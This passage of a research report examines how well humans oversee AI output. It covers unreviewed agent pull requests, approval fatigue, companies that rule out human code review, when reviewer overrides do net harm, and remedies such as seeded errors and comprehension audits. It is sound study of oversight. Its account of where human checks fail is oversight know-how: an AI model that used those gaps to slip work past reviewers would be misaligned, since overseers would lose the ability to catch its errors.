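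Among newcomers, meaning people who had written none of a project's existing code, 87% of merged agent-assisted pull requests had no outside feedback, and the average one took about four hours to merge. Newcomers who worked without an agent drew slightly more reviews than established contributors. Gao and colleagues suspect that people give agents the easy jobs, but they did not analyse the tasks. They also did not link accounts belonging to the same person, so some of these newcomers may be established developers who can merge their own work.

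These results look far worse than those of Bodkin and colleagues, who found that people reviewed about 70% of AI-assisted changes. The two studies cover different projects, and prominent AI developers probably have stricter procedures than popular projects in general. Gao and colleagues' dataset also has a higher proportion of changes from outsiders, which received the least feedback.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes two further studies. Duma and colleagues found that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review, and that when people do get involved, they often steer the agent instead of independently reviewing its code. Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. These findings can both be true, because a study of review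 conversations leaves out changes that nobody discussed. Many agent changes may go unreviewed, while the ones that people do review take more work.

Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners suggests how reviewers choose between the two. Respondents did not reject code just because AI wrote it. They were willing to spend time on a change if it was limited in scope, came with evidence of testing and had an author who would answer questions and maintain the code. Otherwise, they tended to postpone the change, pass it on or reject it. If so, the changes that most need checking can be the least likely to get a proper review, though rejecting or postponing them is safer than approving them unread.

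### Approving an agent's actions

Engineers also check agents while the agents work, by approving or refusing requests to take steps such as running a command. A high approval rate is weak evidence on its own of the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of which would do damage. One user reads each request and refuses exactly those 20. Another refuses 20 at random and stops, on average, less than one of the damaging ones. Both approve 98% of requests. To tell the two users apart, researchers would have to know which requests should have been refused, for instance by planting some damaging ones.

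### Projects that rule out human review

Some companies have gone further and set up projects in which people are not supposed to review the code. Newman and colleagues name OpenAI and StrongDM, which have built what they call software factories, where AI agents develop software with little or no human involvement. StrongDM's instructions to its agents include the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Both companies may still have people review code in other projects.

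Other developers are moving in the same direction without such a rule. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, published a ladder of AI adoption in July 2026 and placed Anthropic on its third step, "pushing toward 4". Bodkin and colleagues describe the third step as one where automatic reviews and controls on what agents receive replace routine human checks, and people step in only for exceptions. On the fourth step, they write, agents start most other agents, and a person oversees hundreds or thousands of them. A pseudonymous OpenAI researcher wrote that staff have little choice but to ask another copy of the model to read a model's output, and thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. These are individual accounts of fast-changing practice, and neither measures how much code people still read.

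Guidelines from OWASP, a software security non-profit, and Debian, a volunteer project that maintains a version of Linux, require human review of every pull request. Hora and Robbes, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found that 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories had a policy on AI. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required some human involvement. These rules may achieve little if reviewers are overloaded, because approving a pull request in a few seconds without comment would satisfy most of them.

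### Has less review let more defects through?

At the company that He and colleagues studied, human review fell sharply, but the available quality measures showed no sudden drop. The share of pull requests that developers merged went from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. A more useful measure is reverts, which undo an earlier change, usually because it caused a problem. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. In the study's statistical model, developers who had adopted AI tools opened about 1.4 times as many reverts by April 2026, but 1.8 times as many pull requests overall.

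They also checked whether developers had to repair AI-authored code after merging it. In the week after merging a change with the AI label, a developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes. But the developer was also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, so these developers were busier in general. The difference between the two figures could easily be due to chance.

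These are good reasons not to assume that unreviewed code is failing on a large scale, but reverts are a coarse measure. Before a faulty change is reverted, somebody has to notice the fault, trace it to that change and choose to undo it instead of writing a fix. A fault that appears months later may never lead to a revert. He and colleagues add that the growing number of pull requests dilutes the share of reverts, that the company may have applied the AI label to safer changes, and that they did not measure incidents or how hard the code is to maintain. They also estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall, but they had no data to show whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

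A real decline in checking might barely change the share of merges that get reverted. Suppose that only reviews with a comment caught serious defects, and that they caught half of the defects in the changes they covered. Then about 80% of defects would have got through when reviewers commented on 39% of pull requests, and about 90% when they commented on 21%. If the code contained defects as often as before, the share of faulty merges would have risen by only about a ninth, and slightly better code or a few catches by AI reviewers would have hidden that rise. The number of defects getting through would still have more than tripled, almost entirely because there was more code.

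In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) measured defects more directly. They compared 2,275 merged pull requests from five coding agents with 2,275 from people, all in popular Python projects. The agents' pull requests introduced bugs as often as the human ones or less often, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

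This is the most reassuring result so far, but it covers only merged changes. Developers rejected nearly a quarter of the agents' pull requests in the wider data, so human judgement had already filtered the sample. The agents also worked mostly on repetitive, well-structured tasks. The data end in November 2025, so they provide little evidence about projects where agents now write most of the code and people review much less of it.

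There is some reason to expect that less code review will do harm in the long run. Bodkin and colleagues report that, before coding agents existed, researchers found fewer defects after release in software with more participation in code review. Reviewers also learn how a system works by reading changes to it. One engineer interviewed by Newman and colleagues called review the main way to understand what was happening in the product, and hesitated to automate it for that reason. Survey respondents were divided on whether review had become less useful for keeping up with the codebase, with 43% agreeing and 38% disagreeing.

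Specific incidents are much harder to attribute to a lack of review. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved its problem but would have disrupted how people view mail "like 99% of the time", which the team noticed only after merging it. The interviewee gave this as an example of code that looks right to anyone without deep knowledge of the product, so it is better evidence that reviewers miss errors than that nobody reviewed the code. Others mentioned "little regressions" and "constant patches" without tying them to particular changes.

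To blame an incident on unreviewed AI code, an investigator would have to show that AI wrote the faulty lines, that nobody reviewed them, and that a review would probably have caught the fault. The last is the hardest to show, because an ordinary review might well have missed the fault, just as the programmers in the laboratory missed most of the silent defects.

Chan and colleagues have proposed collecting this evidence through "oversight effectiveness retrospectives". An organisation would go back over its defects and record how much human and automated review each had received, how serious it was and how long it took to find. Comparing those defects with a sample of sound changes would show whether unreviewed code fails more often. The company in He and colleagues' study already had records of who reviewed each change. Its defect data was probably in its issue tracker, which the researchers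 did not have.

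## Does a human reviewer still improve on the AI alone?

Records of code review show whether a person looked at a change, but not whether the review improved it. Checking makes up for AI errors only if reviewers correct more answers than they make wrong, and in some kinds of work a careful reviewer leaves the result worse than the AI's own version. A false alarm about a summary only wastes time, but a doctor who rejects a correct AI diagnosis usually replaces it with a wrong one.

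### Three comparisons

Researchers can measure how well people do alone, how well the AI does alone, and how well people do with the AI. Most studies compare people with and without the AI. That comparison is useful to a hospital where a doctor has to make the decision anyway, but it can't show whether human review makes an AI system more reliable, because people can improve a great deal just by copying a system that is better than they are.

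*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, an AI system alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's predictions 69%. Giving people the final decision therefore raised the error rate from 27% to 31%.

### What the meta-analyses found

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse by 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39) than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. The results differed greatly between experiments.

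| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of people or AI alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |

The bottom row is the most relevant to AI review because the comparison there is with the AI alone, and tasks move into that row as AI improves. The hotel experiment belongs in it. The same researchers also had people classify bird pictures, with the same type of participants, the same screen layout and an AI that was again right 73% of the time. People were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

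The baseline is slightly unfair to the combination. Whichever scores higher alone in an experiment, the person or the AI, has probably had some good luck, so its score tends to be too high. This bias matters most when people and AI are about equally good, and it is probably too small to explain a loss of 0.54.

Most of the AI systems in those experiments were simple classifiers, not language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI and found a similar pattern. Their October 2026 release covers 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell 0.35 short of the better of people alone and AI alone (0.18 to 0.52). This loss looks larger than in 2024, but the two ranges overlap, and removing eight outlying experiments reduced it to 0.20. Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, so most of them can't show whether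 a human reviewer improves on it.

AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers, which could have introduced errors. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. A model from another company also checked samples. It agreed with 83% to 90% of the decisions about which papers to include and found no errors in the numbers extracted from 30 papers. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so it lags behind the newest models.

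### Doctors with a language model

The best-known medical trial seemed to show that doctors make poor use of a good AI system. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual references. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor belonged to gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

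This study did not quite test review, though, because the doctors wrote their own answers and consulted the chatbot as they liked. Many of them may never have seen an answer as good as the one that scored 92%. The researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts, while eight of the 50 doctors had never used the chatbot before. The scoring also rewarded complete lists of findings, which a language model can write in seconds and a hurried doctor may cut short. The score for GPT-4 alone comes from only three runs through the six cases.

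A later trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), came closer to testing review. It gave 70 doctors the same kind of cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed on how to work with a clinician. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The others answered first, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. In both groups, the system also listed where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed.

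| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors before they saw the AI's analysis | 75% |
| The same doctors after seeing it | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The AI alone did not perform reliably better or worse than doctors using it. The trial was designed to detect differences of about ten points, so it could have missed doctors making the AI's answers slightly better or worse. A better way of working seems to have stopped doctors from losing most of the AI's advantage, but there is no sign that they added to it.

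The AI also misled some doctors. Among doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. Biased answers from the models wiped out much of the gain. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 doctors, again compared doctors who had AI help with doctors who didn't, and found that those with GPT-4 made better decisions about treatment and follow-up.

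In an article covered by Epocrates, a medical reference service, some physicians already argue from results like these that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors, or doctors in charge of AI, on five basic cognitive tasks. Two of the article's four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. The vignette trials are a weak basis for the physicians' claim because a clinician had already examined the patient, decided which facts mattered and written them down. For this reason, Goh and colleagues warn against using their result to justify diagnosis without a doctor.

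### Mammograms sorted by AI

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a different arrangement on 105,934 women who came for breast screening in 2021 and 2022. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. With AI, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also gave the radiologists support in detecting cancers.

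Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women came to light after a clear screening result with AI, compared with 1.76 without it. AI-supported screening met the trial's test for being no worse. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women either way. Radiologists using AI achieved these results with 44% fewer readings, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

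MASAI's results are impressive, but the trial compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't. It didn't test the AI alone, so it can't show directly that the radiologists improved on the software.

Other figures suggest that they did. A 44% cut in readings leaves about 1.12 per examination, so roughly 12% of examinations had two readers and must have received the top score. Yet only 1.5% of healthy women were recalled for further tests, so radiologists dismissed most of the examinations the software ranked as most suspicious. A clinic could also avoid false alarms by recalling only women with even higher scores, but it would then miss more cancers.

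Radiologists and the software also seem to miss different cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested the version used in MASAI on Norwegian screening data. The software gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening and ranked the rest lower. It also gave its top score to 45.0% of the cancers that radiologists had missed and that came to light later, although some of these may not have been visible at screening. A newer version gave the top score to more of the cancers found at screening (93.5%) but to no more of the later ones.

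Radiologists could also see from the scores where cancer was likely. If the Norwegian proportions held in Sweden, about one in 20 of the examinations with two readers showed a cancer, compared with about one in 1,000 of the rest. Second readers therefore spent their time on examinations where cancer was much more common.

### When a person can add something

A reviewer can help most when they know something the AI does not. In the written cases, the doctor and GPT-4 had the same few paragraphs, and GPT-4 made better use of them. A doctor on a ward can ask another question or notice that the patient looks worse than the notes suggest. A lawyer likewise adds information by looking up a citation, but almost none by rereading the brief. In *AutoAnalysis*, people working with AI compared more favorably with people alone, and with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, in experiments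 where the two did different parts of the work. The researchers call this finding exploratory, since those experiments may have differed in other ways.

The evidence is mixed on whether people should make up their minds before they see the AI's answer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first. GPT-4 was better than the doctors at these cases, so being swayed by it raised their scores. On a task where the person knew more than the AI, answering first would probably be better.

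Seeing the doctor's answer first also influenced the AI. In a sample of cases, its list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's 48% of the time when it had seen the doctor's answer, and 3% of the time when it had not. An AI second opinion is a weaker check if the AI has already read the first opinion. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish screening study, kept the AI's and radiologists' initial readings independent. Radiologists read the mammograms without seeing the AI's result, and examinations with a high AI score went to a joint discussion even if no radiologist had flagged them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional reading.

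People also need some way to tell when the AI is likely to be wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and more than 420 members of the public on questions about science, long documents, fact-finding and deception. The model was right 68.9% of the time, and a majority vote of the people was right 49.9% of the time. Using the people's answers when the model was unsure raised accuracy to only 69.3%, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

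The gain could have been larger. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so someone who always knew whether to choose the person's answer or the model's would have scored about 78%. But the model was almost as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence did not identify those questions. The researchers also showed people the model's two most likely answers to the questions it was least sure about. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model had been right and by 5.3 points where it had been wrong, though the smaller rise could be chance. The participants were not experts, who might well have caught more of the model's mistakes.

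On a narrower task, the AI's confidence can be a better guide to which judgements people should check. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) sent the AI's least confident judgements about factual accuracy to several people and took a majority vote. This approach was about 3% more accurate than the AI's ratings alone.

Reviewers can also distrust the AI when they shouldn't. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were truthful. They saw a simulated lie detector's predictions and its confidence in each one. The more confident a prediction was, the more people went against it, especially when it was that someone was lying. Loconte and colleagues think this is partly because people overrate their own ability to spot lies and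 partly because they feel that accusing someone could have bad consequences.

### When overrides do more harm than good

Let *c* be the share of the AI's wrong answers that a reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. An error the reviewer notices but fixes wrongly doesn't count towards *c*, so *c* is at most the catch rate, 1 − *m*. After review, the error rate is

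*p* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*) × *s*.

This is lower than *p* when *p* × *c* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *s*, so the reviewer does net harm once the AI's accuracy exceeds *s*/(*c* + *s*).

The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues gives figures for both. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. A radiologist who followed all 40 of those suggestions would have been correct 70% of the time. The last two columns below are calculated from the radiologists' results.

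| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong | Right overall | AI accuracy above which they do net harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 49% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 72% |

Only the very experienced group did as well as someone who accepted every suggestion, and they barely did so. Wrong suggestions clearly misled the radiologists, who also rejected about a fifth of the right ones. Trials that measure only how much bad advice lowers doctors' scores don't measure the loss from rejecting good advice. They also can't show the net effect in a clinic, which depends on how often the AI's advice is wrong there.

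These thresholds shift because people's behaviour changes with the AI's record. Someone who comes to trust a system corrects fewer of its errors but also wrongly changes fewer of its right answers. An ideal reviewer would override an answer only on strong enough evidence and would never do net harm, though they would add less as the AI improved. Real reviewers don't adjust that well. People using the simulated lie detector that was right 89% of the time did clearly worse than the detector alone, scoring 0.76 against its 0.90 on a measure where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of lies from truth. People also did not reliably improve on a detector that was right 54% of the time.

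So no single accuracy figure marks the point where review becomes harmful. When the AI was 73% accurate, people made its answers worse on hotel reviews and much better on birds. The results of the 2024 meta-analysis suggest that, as a rough rule, overrides start to do harm at about the point where the AI becomes better at the task than the person checking it. For a more exact answer, an organisation has to measure *c* and *s* for its own reviewers on a sample of work where it knows the right answers.

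The more accurate the AI is, the fewer mistakes a reviewer can make and still improve on it. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the AI's errors. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the reviewer helps as long as they change fewer than one in 18 of its right answers to wrong ones. At 99%, the limit is one in 198, and at 99.9%, it is about one in 2,000. Few people judge medical cases or legal arguments that consistently.

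A reviewer can avoid much of this harm by asking for better evidence instead of substituting their own answer. A radiologist who wrongly suspects cancer on a mammogram sends a healthy woman for more tests, which cost money and cause worry but usually clear her. However, if a radiologist wrongly dismisses a cancer that the software flagged, nobody orders the test that would expose the mistake.

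## What keeps human reviewers effective?

Making reviewers more suspicious is a poor remedy for missed errors, because they also send back more good work. Most remedies psychologists have tested either failed to help people find rare targets or also increased false alarms. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven in 2007, including pairing searchers and forcing slower answers. Peltier and Becker report that only one worked. It mixed in bursts of displays where targets were common and told people after each of these displays whether they had been right.

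### Planting known errors

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment in which people searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2% of which contained a weapon. Among these, the researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images, half of which contained a weapon. People then missed no larger a share of weapons when weapons were rare than when they were common. But they also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity (how well they told images with weapons from those without) was about the same. Later studies of cervical-cancer screeners and airport screeners found that bursts improved sensitivity too. The effect of a burst fades within a few dozen images.

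An organisation could do the same in AI review with seeded errors, known errors planted in the work. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered planted targets through a search. In one experiment, 102 students looked for a T among L shapes, and 10% of 250 displays contained one. For about half of the students, the researchers mixed in 50 more displays that all contained a T, which raised the share with a T to 25%. They circled the T in each planted display after the student answered. These students found more of the Ts in the original displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Scattering the planted displays worked about as well as showing them in a burst, and it would let an employer track each reviewer's performance over time.

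The planted targets helped people find only real targets that resembled them. When people searched for a T or an O and every planted target was a T, they found more real Ts but no more Os, and vice versa. An eye-tracking experiment with 32 people may explain this. People looked at about as many items as before (16.8 out of 24, compared with 16.5), but looked first at those resembling the most frequently planted target.

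Feedback was not essential, but it seemed to help with targets that researchers planted less often. Employers should probably limit immediate feedback to planted errors, because Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every display increases the criterion shift.

Becker and colleagues think that planted targets increased sensitivity, but there were too few false alarms to measure it. In the eye-tracking experiment, the share of targets found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. If false alarms had started at 1% and people had only become readier to report a target, false alarms would have risen to about 1.8%. The experiment could easily have missed that increase, which is one more false alarm per person. At work, among 100,000 outputs with 100 errors, such a shift would catch about eight more errors but send back about 800 more good outputs.

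Chen and Howe compared double reading, which breast screening in the Australian state of Victoria uses, with planting targets in extra images. In their simulation of double reading, two people searched each image and a third settled disagreements. In the alternative, one person searched each image and used the time saved to search extra images that all contained planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The participants knew about the planted targets, because a clinic could not hide them from its radiologists.

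When the targets were letters, planting some made people more willing to report one, but there was only weak evidence that it improved sensitivity, their ability to tell targets from non-targets. When the targets looked more like tumours, people caught more of them but also raised more false alarms, and sensitivity was about the same. Chen and Howe therefore did not recommend a clinical trial. Planting may also have slowed people more than Chen and Howe intended. In the letter experiment, people took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image had no target when targets were planted, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading. Each experiment had only 14 first readers.

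Airports have for years used threat image projection, which adds a fictitious gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and tells screeners when they have spotted it. Becker and colleagues cite research in which screeners detected more threats at airports that had adopted the system, and found the work more engaging. The airports may have differed in other ways, though, and the performance data are secret. In the United States, screeners who score below a monthly standard have to retrain. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, point out that the images sometimes look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective.

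AI review would face the same problem, and the errors to plant are more varied than guns and bombs. A lawyer who regularly meets planted fake cases might find more fakes but no more real cases cited for the wrong point. Planted errors may not have to match real ones exactly, because in Wolfe and colleagues' 2007 experiments people found a rare tool more often when another tool was common, but making a water bottle common did not help them find a rare gun. An organisation would therefore have to plant mistakes like the ones its current AI system makes, and update them when the system changes. It would also have to remove every planted error that a reviewer missed, which is easy with a summary but risky with a security hole in working code.

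### Making people answerable

Making reviewers accountable takes less effort than planting errors for them to catch. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, which found that people who saw themselves as accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. But a rule or a signature does not guarantee that people see themselves as accountable. The lawyers who filed invented cases, for example, had signed their briefs and were answerable to a judge.

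In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025), volunteers signed a pledge to do their best before searching for rare targets. The pledge reduced the low-prevalence effect when they searched for letters but not when they searched mammograms for cancers. The researchers had expected that finding cancer might already be motivating enough. Yet volunteers who read an explanation of the task's medical importance missed fewer cancers than those who did not. None had training in reading mammograms, and the groups had only 20 people each, so it isn't clear that professionals who already know the stakes would benefit.

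Patrick Hall, of George Washington University's business school, similarly suggests in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* that bank employees will check AI more carefully if they feel they own the work and its final approval. This fits the mammogram result, but it is his opinion.

Accountability can also shift errors from one kind to another. In another of Kunar and colleagues' experiments, the researchers falsely told volunteers that they were missing about 40% of cancers, when most people missed 20%. These volunteers then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell cancers from normal cases did not change. Volunteers given false feedback about both kinds of error missed as many cancers as before and still raised more false alarms. An employer that punishes reviewers only for the errors they let through should likewise expect fewer missed errors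 but more false alarms. Scoring reviewers accurately on both planted errors and correct outputs would give them a reason to avoid both kinds of mistake.

### Slowing people down

Software can try to make reviewers take more care, for example by making them wait before they approve something. In Wolfe and colleagues' experiments, forced delays did not remove the low-prevalence effect, which is the tendency to miss rare targets more often than common ones. People also searched no more thoroughly when an eye tracker showed them which parts of a display they had not looked at. Video recording helped people find more targets overall, but the low-prevalence effect remained.

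Changing the question people had to answer worked better. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which people had to pick the item that most resembled the target, even if the target was absent. The low-prevalence effect disappeared, but picking an item from every display amounts to a false alarm whenever there is no target. Gillies and Kosovicheva then added a second step, in which people decided whether the item they had picked was the target, and the effect came back in that step.

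A reviewer could name the claim in an AI draft that is most likely to be wrong and then open its source. The source would give the reviewer new evidence instead of another look at the same page, so the result might be better than in the laboratory. This would need testing, and it would still miss errors in the claims that reviewers did not pick.

Another option is to have reviewers give their own answer before they see the AI's. This should prevent them from simply following it, but the trial by Everett and colleagues found no advantage for doctors who answered first. It also requires reviewers to do the task themselves. In Lijo's example, writing the one-page brief by hand first would eliminate the time saved by the AI draft. Answering first makes more sense for judgements that take seconds, such as whether a scan looks suspicious.

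### Choosing and rotating reviewers

An employer can also choose people who are good at finding rare things. Peltier and Becker gave their 141 students a set of short tests. Five measures, including visual memory, sustained attention and introversion, together accounted for more than half of the variation in how well students searched for rare targets. Students who did well on these measures found more targets without raising more false alarms. The best single predictor was how well they searched when half of the displays had a target (a correlation of 0.67).

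Such a test is also quick, because 54 displays at 50% prevalence contained as many targets as 270 displays at 10%. An employer could run a similar test with AI outputs, half of them wrong. Peltier and Becker tested many possible predictors, though, so the relationship might be weaker in another group of people.

Reviewers can also each look for a different type of error. In a study described in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people missed fewer rare targets when each looked for a different type than when everyone looked for all of them. For a legal brief, one reviewer might look up citations while another checks quotations. This helps if each reviewer becomes faster and better at one check, but several people then have to open every document.

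Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted in American Banker, recommends rotating AI review among teams and naming a weekly "AI skeptic" to look for missed errors. Newcomers may trust the system less, and regular reviewers get a break. But people seem to adjust quickly when errors are rare, since the effect of a burst fades within a few dozen images. A newcomer who finds nothing wrong may therefore soon check like everyone else. Rotation can also bring in people who know the work less well, and in *Looks Fine to Me* the less skilled programmers missed more of the silent defects.

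### Limiting the load

None of these remedies gives reviewers more time. Naito starts from the condition that

volume × review time per item ≤ reviewers' available time.

If the review load grows by a share *g* each year and the available time does not otherwise grow, multiplying that time by *k* postpones overload by ln(*k*)/ln(1 + *g*) years. At 30% growth, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the load by 95% (equivalent to *k* = 20) delays it by 11.4 years. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests grew 3.1-fold in a little over a year, so doubling the reviewers would have delayed overload by about nine months. Hiring keeps up indefinitely only if the number of reviewers grows as fast as the load. Breaking a large pull request into smaller ones may make each easier to understand, but reviewers still have about as much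 code to read in total.

Naito's proposal, *Flow-by-Flow*, instead limits how much work reaches reviewers. It applies where anyone can submit, as in patent offices, courts and scientific journals. The institution sets a weekly limit on reviewing hours, and unfinished work carries over. The limit is on hours because a target number of items would push reviewers to rush. To set it, the institution compares past workloads with error rates and stays below the workload at which errors start to rise. It then seeds the work with known errors to check whether reviewers are getting worse at catching them.

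Each submission also gets a score based on features that software can count, such as a patent application's claims, pages and references. A feature at or below the median for the field counts as 1, and one above it counts as its ratio to the median. With equal weights, an application at twice the median on all three features scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If a submission scores too high, or its author has used up an allowance, a person with a verified identity has to wait before it can join the queue. Naito avoids charging money because rich applicants could simply pay. The score doesn't measure whether the content is right, because an AI judge would make its own mistakes and a human judge would use up reviewing time.

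Applicants would try to get around the score. After the European Patent Office introduced a fee for excess claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept their patents just as broad. Limits can also be challenged in court. The US patent office adopted a limit on claims in 2007 and rescinded it in 2009 after such a challenge.

The limit protects reviewers' attention by making submitters wait. If submissions grow by 30% a year and reviewing time stays the same, an institution that can barely keep up today will be able to review only 27% of submissions in five years. It will have to turn away or deter the rest, or let the queue grow. In Naito's simulations, the design postpones overload by a median of three years compared with improving supervision alone. This advantage disappears in most of the simulations if the effect on load fades within about six years. The simulations use assumed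 figures, and Naito presents the design as a way to buy time.

Within a company, managers can act more directly because they decide how much the AI produces. They could stop agents from opening new pull requests while too many await review. This would reduce output, and many managers would probably find that harder to accept than a rise in silent approvals that nobody measures.

### Asking people to explain the work

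Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for AI companies, to test whether anyone understands what the company has built. Independent auditors select a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study it before telling the people responsible. The team then has to answer questions at short notice, in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. They can use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers.

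At least one person must be able to explain each important aspect. The auditors expect a thorough understanding of the design, the code and the process, and good familiarity with the results. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because often no one in the field can.

If the team fails, it must stop developing that work, and the company must pause any release that depends on the work, until the team fixes the gap in its understanding. Repeated failures would suspend the team's right to release anything and force the company to withdraw affected releases. The company must not punish individuals, so that staff have less reason to bluff.

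If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one that fails. If only 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two full-time auditors about three months. The pilot would take around 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, about 52 hours per audit in total, not counting the work of giving the auditors access.

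Nobody has tested this proposal at a leading AI company, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading standards are immature. If every team passed a pilot audit, it would still be unclear whether staff understood their work or the audits were too easy. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand.

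An audit should be good at exposing rubber-stamping, because it's hard for programmers to explain code they haven't read. It would be worse at finding individual errors. A programmer could explain how a billing program works and still not know that it ignores refunds, unless an auditor asked about them.

### One error in a thousand

Suppose an AI system errs in one output in a thousand and, as in the earlier example, a reviewer spends 11.5 minutes on each output and catches 90% of the errors. A full-time reviewer would check about 200 outputs a week and come across an error about every five weeks. Each error caught would take 213 hours of checking. Remedies for inattention can help reviewers keep catching 90% of errors, but they don't reduce that time.

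An organisation could plant errors to give reviewers something to find. To make one output in ten wrong, it would need to plant about 110 errors for every real one, which would add 11% to the reading. It's uncertain how well this would work, because real targets appeared in 2% to 20% of the displays in the experiments by Wolfe, Becker and Chen, far more often than real errors would appear here. If planting errors only made reviewers more willing to reject outputs, as in the example of 100,000 outputs, they would send back about 100 more good outputs for every extra error they caught.

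Planted errors are more dependable for measuring reviewers, especially when real errors are scarce. If one output in 1,000 contains an error, an organisation would need 100,000 outputs to see how reviewers handle 100 real errors, and some way of finding the ones they missed. With 100 planted errors, it could estimate a catch rate of about 84% to within about seven percentage points, at least for the kinds of error it planted.

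Holding reviewers accountable adds little work at any volume, but it doesn't give an overloaded reviewer more time. Having reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer and dividing the types of error between them both add work to every output, so they become harder to sustain as volume rises. Limiting each reviewer's load can protect the time spent on each output, but it holds back more work each year.

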